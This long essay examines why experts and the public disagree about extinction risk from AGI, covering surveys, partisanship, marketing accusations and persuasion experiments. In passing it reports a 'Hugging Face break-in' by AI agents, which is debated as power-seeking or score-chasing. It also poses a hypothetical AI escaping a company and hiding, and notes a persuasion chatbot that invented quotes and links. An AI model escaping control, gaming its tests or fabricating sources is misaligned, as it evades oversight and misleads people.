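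Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind at about the same time and left Google in May 2023. Bengio credits him with explaining why AI that only matched human intelligence would soon surpass it, because computers can pass on what they have learned far faster than people can. Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second. A neural network with 100 billion adjustable numbers, at 16 bits each, contains 1.6 trillion bits. Conveying them by speech would take about 1,300 years, while a data-centre cable that carries 10 billion bits a second could copy them in under three minutes.

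PauseAI quotes an interview in which Bengio asked why neither he nor Hinton had thought about the danger earlier. He blamed psychology, saying it is hard on the ego to accept that decades of one's work might be dangerous, and he believed he "didn't want to think too much about it".

Bengio's account is candid, but people who change their minds often look for a fault to explain their old view. His career and self-image were much the same in 2023 as in 2019, so they don't explain why he changed his mind when he did. The new evidence about how soon AGI might arrive explains the timing better. Pride may have delayed him, but anyone who thought AGI was a century away could have stayed calm without it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has just as much invested in the field and still calls the fear preposterous.

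Bengio warns that self-serving bias can affect both sides, himself included. A scientist who has publicly warned that AI might kill everyone now has a reputation that depends on the danger being real. But Bengio writes in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

### Silence that looks like disagreement

Some researchers kept quiet about their worries. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune as saying that "it was almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". It adds that people laughed on camera the first time somebody raised the risk of extinction at the White House.

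If enough people keep quiet, each can mistake the others' silence for disagreement, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Suppose six of the ten researchers in a department privately think the danger is serious, but each will only say so after hearing two colleagues say it. Nobody speaks, and all ten conclude that their colleagues think the idea is nonsense. If two of the six then speak up anyway, the other four will follow, and opinion in the department will seem to have shifted within a week even though nobody's private view has changed.

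Something like this may have happened in 2023, when hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Obsolete, Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories, followed by Sam Altman and the heads of other AI companies. That autumn, about half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. But ChatGPT had given researchers a reason to change their views, so the survey can't show how many had been worried all along. A survey that asked researchers both what they think and what they believe their colleagues think could show whether pluralistic ignorance still exists.

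Some researchers may also say nothing in public about AGI for a more respectable reason, which is that they think scientists shouldn't make claims they can't support. The physicist Enrico Fermi took this view in 1939 when, as Bengio recalls, he put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down. Leo Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume that it would happen and take precautions.

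### Do people who profit from AI worry less?

If self-interest strongly shaped researchers' beliefs, those on company payrolls should dismiss the danger more than academics do. In Field's survey of experts, industry researchers agreed somewhat more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated and that future AIs will be tools. But they agreed slightly less that AGI is too far away to worry about and that people can always turn AI off. Every industry average is a multiple of 1/14, so probably only 14 people in industry answered these questions, too few for any of these differences to mean much.

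The safety researchers were far more worried than either group. Their jobs depend on other people taking the danger seriously, but they may well have been worried before they took those jobs.

Self-interest is also a suspect explanation because it can be used to explain opposite claims. Critics can blame an AI company engineer's salary when he says the danger is exaggerated, and other critics call it advertising when his chief executive says the danger is enormous.

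### Are the warnings marketing?

Three quarters of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so it is unsurprising that many people suspect the warnings too. A product that could end the world sounds powerful, which may attract investors. Strict rules may also suit a rich company if smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that some of President Trump's allies, including venture capitalists, see the warnings as a ploy by the leading companies to get favourable regulation.

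James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, finds it suspicious that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes his argument that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it.

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), Alex Hanna, a sociologist who studies the AI industry, and Emily Bender, a linguist, argue that companies define AGI to suit themselves. A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender say politicians and executives then use the promise of AGI to avoid dealing with present problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. In Hanna and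 Bender's view, people who expect AGI to save humanity and people who expect it to wipe humanity out both believe in a kind of robot god.

Schmidt's claim illustrates what worries Hanna and Bender, since it uses an uncertain future benefit to excuse a present harm. But nearly all their examples are promises, and warnings tend to encourage regulation. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would do better to make such promises without the warnings. They also treated autonomous AI science as a fantasy. That view was easier to defend in June 2025 than after AI had helped solve long-open mathematical problems.

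*How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, MIT Technology Review, 2025) compares belief in AGI to belief in conspiracies. Heaven sees in it magical thinking, a search for hidden truths and a religious hope of transcendence. He also thinks this belief serves the tech companies' interests and diverts money and talent from tangible problems.

The comparison with conspiracy theories fits believers who won't let the idea be proved wrong. A prophet whose predicted date has passed can choose a later one, and a company can change its definition of AGI, as OpenAI has. But conspiracy theories usually allege a secret plot, whereas the companies building AGI say publicly that they are doing so. Many predictions about AI are also easy to check. For example, a prediction in 2020 that AI would help settle open mathematical problems within six years could have proved false,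 but it turned out to be correct.

Another complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and fraud. A 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, says that a tech elite with enormous power over public debate promotes talk of doom. It links some of this elite to effective altruism and longtermism, which emphasise extreme risks and the far future. In one experiment, reading about extinction did not make people less concerned about present harms. Talk of extinction could still divert legislators' time or charities' money from those harms.

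### Testing the marketing charge

The argument that AI is dangerous is older than the companies building it. Alan Turing said in 1951 that he expected machines to take control, and Nick Bostrom published his book on superintelligence in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. Bengio and Russell are university professors. Hinton gave up his job at Google, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and accused it of gambling with people's lives, an accusation no company would want as publicity. People like these may want attention, book sales or donations, but they aren't selling an AI model.

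PauseAI responds to the charge that warnings about AI risk are marketing by saying that AI companies were almost completely silent about the risks until May 2023. That is overstated, since OpenAI warned in its 2018 charter that AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up AI development. This is partly true, because the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety as a reason for starting them. They may still have been sincere, since someone who believes that AGI is coming and could be dangerous may want to build it before somebody less careful does. Their warnings can also encourage other people to race, by convincing them that AI is worth having first. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever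 wins AI wins".

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, tests the companies' sincerity by their actions: if they think AI is moving too fast, Basu quotes him as saying, they should slow themselves down. But one company can't slow the whole field by itself. Suppose three companies would reach a dangerous system in 24, 26 and 28 months. If only the leader pauses for a year, the second company still gets there in 26 months, so the danger is delayed by only two months and the leader loses its lead. If all three pause for a year, the danger is delayed by a full year. A sincere company might therefore keep going while asking for a law that binds everyone, but an insincere company would do the same.

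Political spending is better evidence of what people in the industry want. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes much AI regulation. One of the network's arguments is that regulation entrenches dominant companies, such as OpenAI. *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026) reports that AI companies also spent millions to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, because he had championed an AI safety bill.

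This counts against the theory that the industry warns of disaster because it wants strict rules. But a narrower version could still be true, because Leading the Future also wants one federal law to override state laws. A company could warn of catastrophe, support a mild federal law and oppose stricter state ones. The spending also gives people a fair reason to doubt executives who call for oversight, as Altman did that September.

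Warnings about AI may be true even when the people giving them stand to gain. Scientists with no product to sell can give a more independent opinion, but they disagree with one another.

### When worry became a matter of party

In 2023, American conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives who were concerned barely changed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found an even larger gap between the parties on whether AI's risks are very serious.

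Attitudes to AI in daily life have changed in the same direction. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited. By 2025 the parties were level, and Colvin reports that by June 2026 Democrats were more concerned than Republicans.

| Date | Question | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
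|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 42% | 45% |
| 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew, in Tech Brew) | 51% | 50% |
| September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 61% | 44% |
| September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% |

A partisan gap over AI had begun to open before Trump called the warnings a "HOAX" in September 2026. Axios (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. Between 2024 and that report, Trump had returned to office and Altman had joined him at the White House to announce a huge investment in data centres. Some liberals may have come to distrust AI because its makers associated with Trump. Political Wire's *One Issue Uniting Democrats and Republicans* (2026) quotes a New York Times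 passage, also from May, that still described unease about AI as common ground. Both reports can be right, since people can share a worry about AI and disagree about the companies.

Some party differences reflect differences in education and work. *The Politics of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research study, found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026, but that the gap became statistically insignificant after controlling for education. Differences in education and work don't easily explain YouGov's trend, because liberals' education and jobs can't have changed enough in three years to produce a 19-point rise.

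Climate change shows how far a partisan split can go. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, campaigned on a promise to fight the greenhouse effect. Ten years later, Republican and Democratic voters still had similar views on whether the world was warming. Then the parties' leaders diverged on the issue, and their voters followed. Trump called climate change a hoax for years before he used the same word about AI.

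Most voters can't check a climate model or an argument about instrumental convergence, so it is reasonable for them to rely on politicians they trust. This becomes a problem when people treat an opinion as a sign of political loyalty. A Republican farmer who changes his mind about climate change has little to gain from being right, because his opinion alone won't affect the climate, but his friends may think he is disloyal and treat him differently. A Democrat who came to doubt the danger of climate change would be in the same position.

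*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes a 2013 experiment that tested how much party leaders influence opinion. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus gave people strong or weak arguments for and against a policy. They told some people nothing about the parties' positions, some that the parties disagreed mildly, and others that the parties were far apart. People in the last group tended to follow their own party even if the other side had the stronger argument, and they felt more confident in their opinions.

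AI hasn't reached that stage, partly because the leaders still give mixed signals. Basu reports that Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, wanted to slow AI development, and that the Republican senator Josh Hawley was investigating its existential risk. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the voluntary safety commitments, signed by six AI companies, that Trump published on 29 September, the same month as the "HOAX" remark. After the midterms, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) urged the party to turn that accord into law and win the issue back. Democrats are divided on whether to halt advanced AI.

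The steady conservative figure is also hard to interpret. Conservatives may have ignored the events of 2026, or those events may have worried them while their leaders reassured them. The rise among liberals does not show that they have learned the argument. A liberal may fear AI only because Trump's friends are building it, which takes no more understanding than dismissing the danger because Trump calls it a hoax.

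### What labels do

"Doomer" can mean someone who thinks that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, or someone who puts the chance at 10% and so expects humanity to survive. The word makes both sound gloomy by temperament, which gives listeners an excuse to ignore their reasons. PauseAI calls AI researchers who reject the risk "deniers", which is just as unfair because it implies that the evidence is as settled as it is for climate change.

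Broader labels cause confusion too. Gage objects that sorting political committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety" hides who is behind them, and she divides the field into six factions instead. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) also describes a range of competing ideologies rather than two sides. For example, Sacks doubts the companies' motives, as do Hanna and Bender, but Sacks wants the government to stay out of the way, while Hanna and Bender want it to hold the companies to account.

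Trump's accord is called "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but Hiscott and Hendrycks explain that he uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Voters who learn the term from him may think it means the chatbot on their phone.

### Religious belief

Religious people who trust God to look after humanity may find it hard to believe that AI could cause human extinction. Other religious people may oppose AGI whether or not it is dangerous, because they think people shouldn't try to create minds.

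There is little evidence on which effect is stronger. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which publishes research on psychology and decision-making, asked Americans about 16 AI concerns. Demographic traits explained only 8% of the variation in how worried people were overall. Political alignment had no significant effect, which fits Pew's finding that Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned that year. Only spirituality and being a woman had noticeable effects, and both were very modest. Spirituality is a poor measure of religion, though, because some people who call themselves spiritual never go to church, and some regular churchgoers would not call themselves spiritual.

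## What happens when people are given the arguments

If careers, distrust and party loyalty decide what people believe about AGI, explaining the argument that it is dangerous should change few minds. But information should make people more worried if the deficit explanation is right. Newcomers' views should change most, because they have the most to learn, and they should end up about as worried as people who already knew the argument. Short readings did not clearly change the minds of the AI experts in Field's survey, but other researchers have tested lectures, headlines, stories and chatbots on other people.

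### An evening at Harvard

The result that seems to best support the deficit explanation comes from a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

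About 180 people came to the event, and 89 of them completed the same anonymous survey before and after it. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Their main question, taken from the AI Impacts survey of researchers, was about the probability of human extinction or something comparable. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would carry on largely without outside interference, and they chose one of seven bands, from under 5% to above 95%.

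The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, or from 50% to 70% if each band counts as its midpoint. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Both figures describe the same answers. With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer in order from lowest to highest, so it can only move by whole bands. If 44 people had already been above 60% before the talk, one more person crossing that line would have moved the median by 20 points. The mean takes account of everyone, including the 54 people whose answers didn't change. Of the rest, 29 moved up and six moved down. If each of those 35 had moved by 20 points, the width of the middle bands, the mean would have risen by about five points ((29 − 6) × 20 ÷ 89), which is close to what happened. The mean is the fairer summary because a third of the audience became more worried and most people gave the same answer as before.

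The effect depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard about the argument.

| Heard before the event | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

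One more person, who had heard nothing at all about the argument, raised their estimate. Newcomers raised their estimates most, as the deficit explanation predicts. But before the talk, people who had heard little about the argument gave much the same estimates as people who knew it well, so ignorance doesn't seem to have been holding their estimates down. Afterwards, the less people had known beforehand, the higher their estimates tended to be.

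Perhaps the experts already knew good replies to Soares. Or perhaps an hour with a persuasive speaker has more effect on people with loosely held opinions, whichever side the speaker takes. In that case, an equally persuasive sceptic might have lowered the same newcomers' estimates. The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to show which explanation is right, since two people out of ten could easily change their estimates by chance.

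### What else could have moved the audience

The audience at the event for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was unusually worried about AI. Their median estimate before Soares spoke was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. At that point, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The deficit explanation is mainly about people who dismiss the danger, and few of them were likely to attend.

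Attendees may also have wanted to please the speaker, since they answered the same question again just after hearing him argue that AI would kill everyone. Anonymity reduces that pressure but does not remove it. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who were surprised by the talk might well remember knowing less beforehand than they did, which would produce part of the pattern in the table.

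The study had no control group, such as a similar audience that heard a talk about something else, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed anyway. The second survey came straight after the event, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and he and his co-author openly list most of the other limits, but someone with less at stake should repeat the study.

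Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to raise their estimates than if they were equally likely to raise or lower them. That rules out chance fairly convincingly, but people may still have raised their estimates out of politeness. Kestin and Soares also point out that people who changed their estimates tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that they had updated their beliefs. That may be right, but people swayed by a good speaker would also feel more confident.

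### Asking people whether an argument moved them

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, asked 100 Americans to read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk. Reading took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a similarly casual poll with a much weaker result. Its organisers asked people for the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed them one of 11 short arguments, and asked again. In the main round, 65% gave the same answer, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3%.

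The difference is probably due in large part to how the question was asked. Wilson asked people to judge how much the text had changed their views right after they read something alarming, and 20 of his 100 readers were friends and family. AI Impacts compared people's answers from before and after reading. In that study, 15% gave a lower answer after reading an argument for danger. This suggests that a good part of the upward movement was noise, since people who can't remember exactly where they put a slider will sometimes set it too high and sometimes too low.

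AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which was presented as a reason AI might threaten humanity but whose only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was among the three worst arguments at raising people's estimates, but they rated it the third most *compelling* of the 11, which suggests that some of them weren't following the reasoning.

More information could reverse the effect. In the first, very small round, each argument had counterarguments underneath, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. In the main round, the argument from expert opinion did worst. Its claim was that experts give a substantial probability to extinction, such as 5%. A commenter suggested that some readers had moved towards that number, which would be sensible, because the average participant had started at 24%. If so, some of the public are more worried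 than they would be if they knew what researchers think.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, ahead of those about AI agents with bad goals. Wilson's text on literal goals and instrumental convergence also came last of his four, behind a story about gradual loss of control, although the differences between his texts could be due to chance. If the deficit explanation were right, teaching people about instrumental convergence should have the largest effect, because it is the idea newcomers are least likely to know.

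### Do headlines about extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the critics' complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) describes three experiments they ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, far more than in the Harvard survey. The first and third experiments included only Americans, and half of the 3,000 people in the second were British.

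One group read the headlines and opening lines of five articles about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is roughly equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point. In every group, including the control group, people still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

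The results on present harms were mixed. In the first experiment, extinction headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause these harms. In the second, the headlines lowered ratings of how serious the impact would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which is what the critics fear. In the third and largest experiment, those ratings of seriousness did not change significantly.

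Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for the number of tests, because at the usual 5% threshold three or four would look true by chance even if all were false. After the correction, the one result in the critics' favour had a p-value of 0.051, just above the threshold. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right but is a weaker claim than their paper's title.

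The experiments also suggest that a rise in concern need not mean people have understood the arguments. Reading a few headlines made people think AI more dangerous, though headlines are too short to explain orthogonality or instrumental convergence. The Harvard audience could have become more concerned for the same reason, without learning anything about why control might fail.

### Jobs, nerve agents and a real break-in

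Trippenbach and colleagues measured what would get people to act, and found that messages about jobs and children worked better than messages about extinction. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, organisations that campaign, help others campaign or advise on policy.

The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. The respondents, all American, saw four messages at a time, 15 times, and each time picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. This method is good at ranking messages, but it can't show whether any of them changed a belief. Even if all 18 had terrified everyone, one theme would still have ranked last. Someone who was sure that AI could kill everybody might also have picked a message about jobs because they thought a petition about jobs was more likely to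 achieve something.

Some details complicate the message to campaigners. Extinction came fourth of the six themes, not last, among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, which doesn't fit well with the theory that people turn away from reminders of death. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

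*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* tested more directly what raises concern. In the study, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a risk such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or AI-designed chemical weapons. Half of the stories followed a single victim, and the others gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Concern rose after every story, and slightly more after those about a single victim, apparently because they were more vivid. The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was also the only purely hypothetical one.

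This is a problem for the deficit explanation. Readers who were given statistics learned how many people a danger affects, which is what they needed to judge its size, but they ended up less worried than readers who learned about one person.

Making a danger feel close doesn't reliably change opinions, either. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people used AI to help them imagine how two long-term policy risks, neither about AI, would affect their own lives. Afterwards, the risks felt much closer to them than to people who had written about something unrelated, but their attitudes changed less reliably.

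The best support for the deficit explanation may come from focus groups held in the summer of 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which participants reacted to a script as they listened. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. In August the researchers replaced the warnings with a plain account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well.

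These were small groups with no control, and the script had changed in other ways too, including a new admission that the risk sounds like something from Hollywood. Still, the participants lacked a relevant fact, and hearing it seems to have changed their minds. New evidence had also changed Bengio's mind, when he already knew the argument. In Engagious's July round, participants supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

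### Talking it over with a chatbot

Unlike a lecture or a headline, a chatbot can answer each person's own objections. Most good experiments on this concern conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) varied how an AI argued with people who believed in one. Telling the AI to be brief roughly halved the length of the conversations but made no clear difference to how much it changed people's beliefs. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them also made no clear difference. The AI was clearly less persuasive only when researchers told it to argue without evidence or reasoned counterargument.

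So most of the persuasion can come from facts and reasons. But conspiracy theories are mostly about past events, which have records to cite, whereas there is no record of an AI takeover.

People can also change a belief without learning to judge the next claim. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with AI made people believe less misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at spotting it by themselves. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring understanding separately from agreement.

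*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* describes a chatbot built to convince people that AI is likely to kill everyone. Its makers say that about a third of its replies are basically perfect, and they cite users' ratings on a scale that ends at "completely changed my mind". Rating was optional, however, and some users gave the chatbot zero because they already agreed, while some AI safety researchers, who presumably agreed too, rated it highly. One critic showed that the chatbot had invented a figure, a quotation and several links. Another asked whether the same method could turn people against vaccines. The makers replied that the method depends on being right, but they keep the prompt private because they worry that somebody could adapt it to argue for anything.

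### Learning by using AI

Some people think *fear* of AI comes from ignorance, and that using AI would cure it. There is about as much evidence for this as for the opposite view.

The University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* describes an experiment in which one group did a set of tasks with ChatGPT and another without it. Afterwards, the ChatGPT users felt more positive about AI and were less likely to want the government to restrict it. They were no more afraid for their own jobs, but they were more supportive of job guarantees and retraining. In interviews for *SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* (2025), a student said that understanding AI "has made me fear it less". The students' fear was mostly that AI would take over their field.

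Surveys also find that people who use AI are more optimistic about it. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) found that American users of generative AI expected better things from it than non-users, even after allowing for age, education and politics. These surveys can't show whether using AI makes people optimistic or optimists are quicker to try it.

Showing people a chatbot's faults doesn't necessarily alarm them. *Safety Nudges* (2026) added warnings about possible problems to people's conversations with chatbots as they happened. Participants came to think chatbots were slightly less accurate, but didn't become more concerned about the risks of AI.

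All this is little evidence of whether people would fear AGI less if they understood it. Someone who drafts a report with ChatGPT learns that it is useful and sometimes wrong, but nothing about whether a much more capable system would let people switch it off. On that question, users' greater optimism is no better informed than the alarm newcomers feel after a lecture.

### Telling persuasion from comprehension

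None of the trials about AI risk tested whether people could follow the argument. AI Impacts asked participants whether they understood it, but their answers mostly measure how confident they felt. *Paper Summary* describes an older series of tests on 500 American and Dutch people, which counted people as more aware of the risk if a video or article raised their estimate of it. Between 26% and 64% of viewers or readers met that definition, depending on the item. Someone who learned a great deal but concluded that the danger was smaller than they had thought would not have counted as more aware.

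A better study would begin by quizzing people on the arguments, with questions they could answer correctly while rejecting the conclusion. Participants might explain why a machine without feelings could still act to avoid being switched off, then do the same for a machine not mentioned in the reading, so that memorising an example wouldn't help. Both sceptics and believers would have to accept the questions as fair.

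It would also need at least three groups, chosen at random. One would read the argument, another would read something equally long and alarming with no reasoning in it, and the last would read about an unrelated subject. Suppose the results came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| What the group read | Passed the quiz | Worried about AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated subject | 20% | 40% |
| Alarming text with no reasoning | 20% | 50% |
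| The argument | 60% | 52% |

The share of readers who were worried was 12 percentage points higher among those who read the argument than among those who read the unrelated text. Comparing only those two groups would suggest that the information caused the increase. But the alarming text raised the share by 10 points without teaching readers anything. If the share had stayed at 40% among those who read the alarming text, the deficit explanation would look much stronger.

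A fourth group could read the argument together with the best replies to it. If concern fell back while quiz scores rose, the information people had been missing would be information that supports the sceptics. AI Impacts' dummy argument would also be worth including, since people who understand the subject should be able to tell it from a real one.

Researchers could also test how much of the effect depends on people not being wary. In the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), randomly chosen participants saw a warning before talking to an AI that was trying to change their views, and the warning helped them resist. A warning did not help in *Just the Facts*, which suggests that the result may depend on the subject, so warnings would be worth testing with AGI.

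Deliberative polling already offers a way to run a longer and more balanced test. Ordinary people read a briefing, question experts and discuss the subject in small groups. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one such poll from October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States and a control group of 273. The poll covered decisions that algorithms make about jobs, housing and healthcare. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a project the following month with Meta, Microsoft and other companies, in which 503 Americans and Indians discussed AI agents. They were cautious about using agents for medical or financial tasks, but open to it if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it.

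Neither event was about extinction. Organisers of a similar event about AGI would need a briefing that both Soares and a sceptic such as LeCun accepted as fair. They would also have to ask participants how much they knew about the argument before anyone explained it to them, and repeat the survey some months later.

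## People who understand the argument and reject it

A small group of forecasters has been through something like the long, balanced test that nobody has yet given the public. In summer 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, held a tournament that revealed large disagreements about AI between specialists and good general forecasters. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people from both backgrounds, some worried about AI and others sceptical, to find out why they disagreed. The institute published the findings in 2024 as *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. An adversarial collaboration is a study that opponents carry out together.

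Participants learned a lot and heard the other side's opinions at length, but their beliefs did not change dramatically, and most of the disagreement remained. If the sceptics had disagreed only because they didn't know the argument, hearing it should have closed most of the gap. Twenty-two people can't represent all sceptics, though, and people who join a debate as members of a camp may be slow to change their minds.

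### Looking for the point of disagreement

The organisers used cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's forecast, to find out what the disagreement depended on. The study's published data, *adversarial-collab*, contain each participant's forecasts of the risk given different answers to each crux.

Suppose Anna puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% and Ben puts it at 2%. The crux is whether, by 2030, an AI will have escaped from a company and stayed hidden for a month.

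| | Chance that it escapes | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% | 45% | 20% | 30% |
| Ben | 10% | 11% | 1% | 2% |

Both would become more worried if an AI escaped, so the question matters to both. But Anna would still be at 45% and Ben at 11%. If no AI escaped, they would be at 20% and 1%. Most of their disagreement must come from something else, and waiting until 2030 won't settle it.

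Part of the disagreement is about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years, whereas the collaboration covered the next hundred. Somebody who expects the danger in 2600 can accept every step of the argument and still think today's governments have more urgent problems.

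### Cautious predictions and cautious decisions

Rob Bensinger, whose definition of AGI is the one Field used, thinks four differences in mindset help explain why machine learning researchers disagree about the risk. He himself expects disaster unless something changes.

Cautious predictions are different from cautious decisions. Bensinger quotes Yudkowsky's 2001 example of planning a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. In Bensinger's view, researchers who predict that AI will have modest effects are being cautious like the accountant when they should be cautious like the engineer.

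Another disagreement is over whether to wait for a clear alarm or act before one. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no event would make it obvious to everyone that the time had come to worry about AGI, because people would always be able to argue about what the warning signs meant. The Hugging Face break-in fits his argument quite well, since people who have read the same reports disagree about whether the agents were seeking power or a better test score.

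The third difference is in how much people rely on familiar systems to judge AGI. AlphaGo never hurt anyone, but that is reassuring about AGI only as far as AGI resembles AlphaGo in relevant ways. Bensinger thinks many researchers assume this resemblance without defending it. The last is that some people think about extinction in the abstract, as a theme in novels, while others think of it as something that would happen to their families.

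One reader objected that Bensinger treats sceptics as people who share his picture of the world and make bad choices within it, when many of them don't share it. They doubt that a chain of abstract reasoning can establish anything so dramatic without direct evidence, and if a survey asks them for the probability of extinction, the number they write down may mean very little to them. This seems a fair criticism. A person can read everything Bensinger has written and still doubt what abstract arguments can prove, and that doubt is a reason for rejecting his case. Waiting for other people to worry first and thinking of extinction as fiction are failings that nobody would offer as reasons.

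### Trends and thought experiments

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, describes a similar divide in *More Is Different for AI*. People who take what he calls the engineering approach study existing systems and extend the trends they find. People who take the philosophical approach use thought experiments, such as the paper-clip machine, to work out what far more capable systems might do. He says the engineers tend to think the philosophers are confused and have no evidence, while the philosophers think most of the engineers' work has nothing to do with long-term safety. He puts the typical machine learning researcher's sympathy for the philosophical approach at about 0%.

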